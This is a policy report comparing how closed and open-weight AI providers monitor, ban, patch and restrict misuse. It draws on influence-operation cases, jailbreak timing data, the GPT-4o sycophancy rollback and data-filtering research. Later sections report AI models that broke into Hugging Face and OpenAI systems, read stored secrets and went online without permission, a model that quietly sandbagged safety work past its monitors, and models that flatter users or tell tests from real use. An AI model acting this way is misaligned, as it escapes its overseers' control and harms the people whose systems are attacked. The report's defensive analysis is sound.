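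A single question about a login page may look innocent, so the provider also searches for patterns across conversations and accounts. Ten accounts that share a payment card and all ask about the same hospital are much more suspicious than one account asking about it. Such searches can also reveal a distillation campaign, but they all reduce users' privacy somewhat. If the evidence is strong enough, the provider suspends the accounts.

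The remaining steps affect every user. The provider can change a filter or retrain the model so that the same trick stops working for everyone. It can also restrict the model to approved customers or withdraw it.

| Step | Closed model | Model whose weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Tie requests to an account | Yes, though people can lie about who they are | No, the developer doesn't know who runs a copy |
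| Screen requests and answers | Yes | Only if whoever runs the copy wants a filter |
| Link suspicious sessions | Yes, across all customers | No |
| Suspend a user | Yes, though the user may come back | No |
| Correct the filters or the weights | Yes, for everyone at once | The developer can publish a correction but can't make anyone install it |
| Restrict or withdraw the model | Yes | No, once people have copies |

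A company that runs an open-weight model as a service can take all six steps with its own customers. For instance, DeepSeek can ban someone from its app, but that person can then download R1 and keep using the model without DeepSeek.

A license is a weak substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models despite a license that prohibited it. It also notes that the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards beforehand.

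### What providers have caught, and how late

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. The company doesn't allow access from Russia, but the operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russians ran a fake research center in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. They used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on its scale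 for such campaigns, the first it had disrupted at that level.

The Iranians invented seven journalists and offered their articles to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. About a dozen outlets had published or republished them, including one with almost two million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments attracted little attention. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found more generally that stories planted in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did.

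Antoniuk's account doesn't explain how OpenAI first found either group, so it is unclear whether the company's own software or an outside tip alerted it. The bans may also have achieved little. OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, with ChatGPT making some of the work easier. Unwitting employees had written much of what the Russian center published, and they could continue without ChatGPT.

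The bans were probably less valuable than what OpenAI learned. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which described activities that OpenAI could not otherwise have seen. Chinese operators did the same. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, and OpenAI could read those reports. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers another group of accounts that had ChatGPT polish their work reports. The developer of an open-weight model would not have seen any of these reports.

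If a provider bans a user at the first forbidden request, it loses the chance to learn about the rest of the operation, but if it keeps watching, it lets the operation continue.

Anthropic caught a more directly harmful campaign in September 2025. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the targets. By its own account, Anthropic noticed the campaign itself, but its safeguards did not stop the attackers from breaking into a few of the targets.

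Threat reports cover only the campaigns that a provider caught and decided to publish, so a long list of bans could mean good monitoring or a great deal of misuse. Outside investigators could help distinguish the two. If they independently uncovered 20 campaigns that had used a provider's model, and the provider had already banned five of them, it would probably be catching about a quarter. The true share might be lower, because the clumsiest campaigns are the easiest for both investigators and the provider to find.

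### How long safeguards hold against experts

The UK's AI Security Institute has bypassed the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, but doing so now takes longer. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads one of the Institute's testing teams, reported that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. This 42-fold increase is in line with the 40-fold difference in the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

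The report found this improvement only for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies put the time needed to break the safeguards at 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies credited the gains to companies' investment in safeguards, and also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies' team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT, which suggests that experts still need hours rather than days.

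Seven hours is not much of an obstacle to a determined criminal, so it matters how soon the provider notices. Let S be the time an attacker needs to find a working jailbreak and D the time the provider needs to detect and block it. If the attacker starts searching again after each block, they have a working one for a fraction D / (S + D) of the time.

| Time to find a jailbreak | Provider blocks it after a day | Provider blocks it after an hour |
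|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 86% |
| 7 hours | 77% | 12.5% |

The 42-fold improvement in safeguards makes only a modest difference if the provider takes a day to block a jailbreak, but it shuts the attacker out most of the time if the provider takes an hour. The calculation assumes that the second jailbreak is as hard to find as the first, and real attackers may know several. But it shows why safeguards and monitoring are more effective together than separately. For public weights, D is infinite because the developer can never block a jailbreak on someone else's computer, so the attacker needs to succeed only once.

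Friendly testers can find many of these weaknesses first. The AI Security Institute says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safety rules in general rather than for a single request. Public claims of jailbreaks are harder to interpret. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak, but Anthropic said it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

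### Undoing a bad update

In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The update, released on April 25, changed GPT-4o, then the service's main model. The new version praised bad ideas and agreed with users when it should have corrected them. Users soon complained, and on the night of April 27 OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

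The fault therefore lasted about four days. Users did not have to install a fix or even know that something was wrong. But because of central control, the fault had also reached everyone, at a time when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users.

A provider can limit this danger by giving each update to a few people first, but this helps only if somebody measures the right thing. If OpenAI had started with 1% of its users, at most about five million would have encountered the flattery in the first week. OpenAI did try the update on a small group, and the results looked good because people seemed to like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and that the company had no specific test for flattery.

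This kind of mistake may become more common. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, which makes it easier for developers to miss a dangerous ability before release. A developer that learns less from testing has a greater need to be able to correct its model afterwards.

Someone running an open-weight model could also have undone the flattering update by going back to the old file, or might never have installed it. For a fault that annoys or misleads the user, having one's own copy is therefore a reasonable alternative to relying on a provider that can fix it for everyone.

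Providers can also correct a safeguard by loosening it. After tightening Fable 5's filter in June, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, while aiming to block the other risky requests Fable 5 blocked.

### Giving defenders a head start

A provider can also release a model in stages, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models. It gave Mythos 5, for example, only to partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program, so that they could repair software before criminals had a model able to find the same flaws. Developers cannot do this with public weights, because attackers can download them the same day as defenders.

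Companies have repaired many flaws since then. Martin wrote in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the core of Linux, the open-source operating system, had been repaired in a single month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Neither article separates Mythos' contribution from that of other models, so it is hard to know how much the staged release achieved.

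Most of Mythos' early users were also not the organizations in greatest danger. When AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn, the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords and unprotected systems. A large software company can use Mythos to repair its product, but a hospital still has to install the repair and change its old passwords. Access restrictions can also fail, as the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview showed.

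### Where banned users go

Someone banned from one service can often find another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write instructions that appeared to be for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes this as a general pattern, with operators using different models for different stages of their work. Each provider then sees only part of the operation, and that part may not look serious.

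On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed their low cost largely to free hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to closed ones, both of which are ways around providers' controls. A reseller opens accounts with a provider and passes on other people's requests. The provider can still screen the requests, but it doesn't know who they come from, and if it bans the reseller's account, the customers can move to another.

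A banned user who switches to an open-weight model escapes the provider's monitoring completely. They lose only the difference in capability between the two models, which for hacking is about five to seven months of progress. Imposing that delay can still be worthwhile, particularly soon after a big improvement. For writing propaganda, though, a model from last year is probably good enough.

Victims can detect some attacks themselves. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found current attack software noisy and therefore easy to spot, although it warned that future versions might be stealthier. The agency also said that ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it had seen. These defenses work whether the attacker uses a closed model, an open model or no model at all.

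### When a provider misses its own failures

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running with reduced safeguards for a test. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out serious alerts, discovered the intrusion. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the company had removed the intruder. At that point the company knew the intruder was an AI system but didn't know which model was responsible.

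OpenAI named its own models five days later. OpenAI (2026) says its security team had also noticed unusual activity, but acknowledges that Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two companies got in touch.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. A month earlier, one of the company's teams had seen its models going online without permission. The monitoring had worked, but people did not act on it. On July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's models also began breaking into some of the company's own systems. They could eventually read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool.

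After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the models involved, a research prototype, and barred its researchers from using it. It could not have done that if the weights had been public. But the case counts against the claim that central control keeps models safe, because OpenAI had more control over these models than any provider has over a released one. They ran on its own computers, for its own staff, in an environment it had designed to be isolated. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer.

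Monitors can miss quieter failures too. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the model had underperformed on safety research without making this obvious, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. This is particularly worrying if companies rely on models to test the safeguards of other models, because a model that underperforms as a tester could report that faulty safeguards work.

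After closed models refused to analyze the attack, Hugging Face ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it said would usually take days. This also kept the attack data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an emergency, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on closed models. OpenAI later let Hugging Face into a program that gives trusted defenders access to its models' hacking abilities. Other organizations could apply in advance.

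### Can developers build protection into open weights?

If nobody can monitor a model after release, its developer can try to keep it from learning the most dangerous material. Someone with the weights can easily reverse refusal training, because the model still has the knowledge. Özcan and her co-authors point out that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to a new task. If the developer removes dangerous documents from the training data, an attacker who wants the missing ability has to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more skill and computing power than reversing refusal training.

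The best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch without text related to biological weapons, and found no loss of unrelated abilities. The protection withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. But the models could still use dangerous information in a prompt, so a user with the right documents or a search engine could supply what the training had left out. The models were also small, and a much larger one might infer more of the missing material.

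Moonshot tried this approach on Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyberattack material from its training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The removal doubled the model's failure rate but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%. In AISI's tests, the finished model still performed about as well as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.

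Hacking ability may be especially hard to remove from a model, because a model that understands programs well enough to repair them also understands much of what it takes to attack them. A developer cannot remove one ability without damaging the other. Knowledge of how to make a particular virus more dangerous is easier to separate from the rest of biology, although removing it would hinder some vaccine researchers.

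Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model requires no user accounts and no access to anyone's conversations, and the protection lasts even if the developer goes bankrupt. But the developer has to decide in advance what is dangerous and cannot add to the list later. Closed developers also have a reason to do this, because someone who steals the weights would not get the knowledge that was left out.

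### Do more outside eyes fix faults faster?

Supporters of open-source software have long argued that public code is safer because more people check it. In 1999 the programmer Eric Raymond summed this up as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) applies the argument to AI, saying that open-weight models can be a foundation for more secure systems because anyone can examine them, whereas only a closed model's developer can look inside it. The article doesn't compare how quickly people found or fixed faults in the two kinds of model.

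Openness helps more with finding faults than with fixing them. Researchers can freely test an open-weight model and study its internal calculations. But public access doesn't guarantee that anyone looks in the right place; the Heartbleed bug, for example, remained in public code for two years.

Many people can spot faults in closed models too. Users discovered the changes to Grok and the flattery in GPT-4o, and Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, all without access to the weights. If a fault appears in ordinary conversation, people are likely to notice it soonest in the model with the most users. Access to the weights matters more for finding rare or deliberately hidden faults, though investigators may also need the training data.

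Software and weights differ more in how faults are fixed. A programmer who finds a mistake in Linux can point to the faulty line and propose a new one, and others can check that the change does what it should. Nobody can trace a model's tendency to flatter people to a single line, so the usual remedy is more training. That may change other behavior too, so someone has to test the whole model again. Outsiders can retrain and test a small open-weight model, but few people besides the developer have enough chips to do so for the largest ones.

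A corrected model then has to reach the people who use it. Downloaded weights are files with no built-in connection to the developer, so they stay the same until somebody replaces them. People also publish modified versions of models. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, many of them modified versions of others. If a developer corrects the original, each modified version keeps the fault until its maintainer repeats the work, and some maintainers will have stopped updating their versions.

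Suppose a million copies of a model exist, and 90% of them are corrected. If the fault made the model give bad medical advice, this protects most of the people at risk. But it may achieve almost nothing against a fault that lets the model help with cyberattacks, because the 100,000 uncorrected copies probably include nearly all of those that belong to criminals, who have good reason to keep the old file. The many-eyes argument is therefore strongest for faults that harm the user, who wants them fixed, and weakest for misuse. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gave a related warning in an earlier debate over open models, saying that more people can find and fix a vulnerability but more can also exploit it.

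A closed provider's correction reaches the criminals along with everyone else, provided they are still using the closed model.
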